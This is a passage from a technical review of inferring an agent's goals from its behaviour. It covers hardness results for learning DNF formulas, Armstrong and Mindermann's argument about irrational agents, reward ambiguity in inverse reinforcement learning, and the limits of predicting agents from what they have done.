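Computation is the harder problem. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) credits Leslie Valiant's founding paper on PAC learning with showing that DNFs are efficiently learnable when the number of terms has a fixed limit. One way to do this is to rewrite the DNF as a conjunction of clauses. For example, "closed, on; or open, in" is equivalent to

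(closed or in) and (on or open) and (on or in).

Each clause takes one atom from each term, so fixing the number of terms keeps the number of possible clauses manageable. The learner starts with all of them and deletes any that a positive example violates. The result classifies states well but is not a list of goals. Goal inference needs *proper* learning, in which the output is a DNF, and the same 2013 paper notes that this is known to be hard.

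The 2013 paper shows that, without a fixed limit on the number of terms, learning DNFs is hard even for learners that may return any kind of classifier, provided that certain random constraint-satisfaction problems are hard. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming instead that there are simple functions whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm learns DNFs once the number of terms grows with the number of variables, however slowly.

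*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) builds on the 2021 result. For any fixed power *t*, it describes DNFs with a constant number of terms that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from *n*ᵗ examples, where *n* is the number of variables. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. It is compatible with Valiant's result, because his method also needs more data as the number of terms grows.

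The best known general algorithm, by Klivans and Servedio, takes time

2 to the power of roughly *n*^(1/3),

according to *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020). This is still exponential, but far better than LFST's 2ᴺ for large numbers of variables.

These are worst-case results, and an agent's goals may be much easier to learn. If a goal is a single term, the learner can keep the atoms that all the positive examples share. If every goal has at most three atoms, the learner needs to consider only the terms of that size, and just 4,526 of them cover a given state with 30 variables, compared with more than a billion terms of any length. LFST would have to generate terms in order of length to benefit from this limit.

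Being able to ask questions also helps. In 1988, Dana Angluin showed that a learner can efficiently identify any DNF without negated variables if it can ask whether a chosen example is positive and whether its current formula is correct, receiving a counterexample if the formula is wrong. A SMILE critic also replies to a formula with a counterexample, but only from its own memory, so its acceptance doesn't mean that the formula is correct. Jackson's Harmonic Sieve uses only questions about chosen examples and also works for DNFs with negated variables. Its guarantee is for examples drawn uniformly at random, and it outputs a function close to the DNF. A passive observer can't ask such questions, but someone who can set up the room can in effect ask whether a particular state satisfies the agent, for instance by leaving the lamp on.

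### Agents that may be irrational

The assumptions so far link the agent's actions to its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the agent is. They represent the agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy (a choice of action for every state). The observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

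Any reward function can produce the observed policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. More observations can't help, since the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann add that no course of action is safe for someone who wants to serve the agent's unknown reward, because whatever that person does, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

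The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and construct three simple pairs that explain any policy. For the agent in the door-and-lamp world, they are the following:

- The agent wants nothing and just follows its rules.
- The agent gets a reward for each action that its rules prescribe, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
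- The agent gets a penalty for each of those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to generate it. These three contain almost nothing more, so they are close to the simplest possible. None of them includes the goal "closed and on".

The behaviour of an agent that wants R and plans well also fits an agent that wants the opposite of R and plans as badly as it can. Reversing both the goal and the planning takes only a short piece of program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. LFST's labels have the same ambiguity, because they fit both an agent that stops because it has what it wants and one that gives up as soon as it reaches a state it hates.

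Two explanations that are "about equally simple" may still differ in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a difference of ten bits makes the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. But the difference in length depends on the programming language used to write them, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable for this purpose.

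Their argument also needs the reasonable explanation to be clearly more complex than the three artificial ones, but they only conjecture that it is. They point out that a reasonable explanation of a person would have to specify every bias, including how much irrelevant numbers affect what the person will pay for chocolate and how much they affect what the person will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone may not contain this information.

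A strong objection to the conjecture is that each artificial pair includes a description of the whole policy, and the shortest such description might be the agent's real goal and its real way of planning. In the door-and-lamp world, "wants the door closed and the lamp on, and takes a shortest route" is much shorter than a table of actions for every state once there are many variables. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the artificial ones, or simpler. A similar worry would apply to physics, where a "law" could just list every event, but physicists still find simplicity useful.

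This objection works best for an agent that really has a goal and plans for it in a regular way. A person's behaviour may have no short description of that form. The objection also doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which stays close in complexity whether or not the conjecture is true. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about what others want.

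### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

If the observer does assume that the agent is rational, the reward is still not unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a standard result, that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ(s) attached to each state. With discount factor γ, the rewards r and

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

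lead to the same behaviour, where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. Along any endless path, the added amounts cancel except for the first, −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan from that starting state. Munzer and colleagues used this freedom when they adjusted their scores to obtain simpler rewards.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the agent receive a reward of 1 for each moment it waits in a goal state and 0 otherwise. If the goal state has a potential of 10 and all other states have 0, the reward for waiting becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the reward for moving into the goal state becomes 9. The original reward describes an agent that likes being in the goal state, while the new one describes an agent that likes arriving there and would lose 10 by leaving. The two agents behave identically, so no recording of their behaviour in this world can distinguish them.

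*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour does not determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. The door-and-lamp world has eight states and four actions, including stopping, so there are 32 unknown rewards. A policy that gives a probability to each action has only 8 × 3 = 24 free values. Even if the observer knows the discount factor and assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate, they need eight more restrictions to determine the rewards. Fixing one action's reward in each state would supply them. But if that action were "stop", the observer would be fixing in advance what LFST tries to learn.

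Other work accepts a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities that have a solution exactly when the agent's behaviour fits a model in which attention has a cost. Each solution provides a possible utility function and cost of attention. Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity remains under the three most common models of behaviour, and exactly how an agent may depart from each model before the inferred reward is wrong. They also distinguish rewards that help a machine imitate someone, which need not match that person's intentions, from rewards meant to explain the person, which must.

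An agent may also still be learning what it likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such an agent's actions but not its rewards. They first assume only that the agent's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the agent by copying its latest choice. But an agent that has settled on one option gives little sign of how much it dislikes the others, and for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is an agent for which the total error keeps growing in proportion to time.

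The observer can recover more if the agent's choices remain partly random and follow the exponential rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this rule, estimates based on how often the agent has chosen each action become accurate on average if the agent's own estimates converge to the truth. If the rule's parameter β is 1, someone who chooses tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% values tea about 1 unit more than coffee, since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1. If β is 2, the same choices imply a difference of only half a unit. The occasional choice of coffee is informative only because the observer assumes a particular relation between mistakes and preferences.

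Correctly inferring an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows which outcome the system tries to maximise, and the system correctly predicts the effects of both treatments in its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed so far. Under one, the second treatment succeeds in 80% of the new patients and the first in 20%. Under the other, the second succeeds in 40% and the first in 80%. The system's choice depends on which model it has learned, and the observer can't tell which from its past behaviour, because that is the same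 in both cases.
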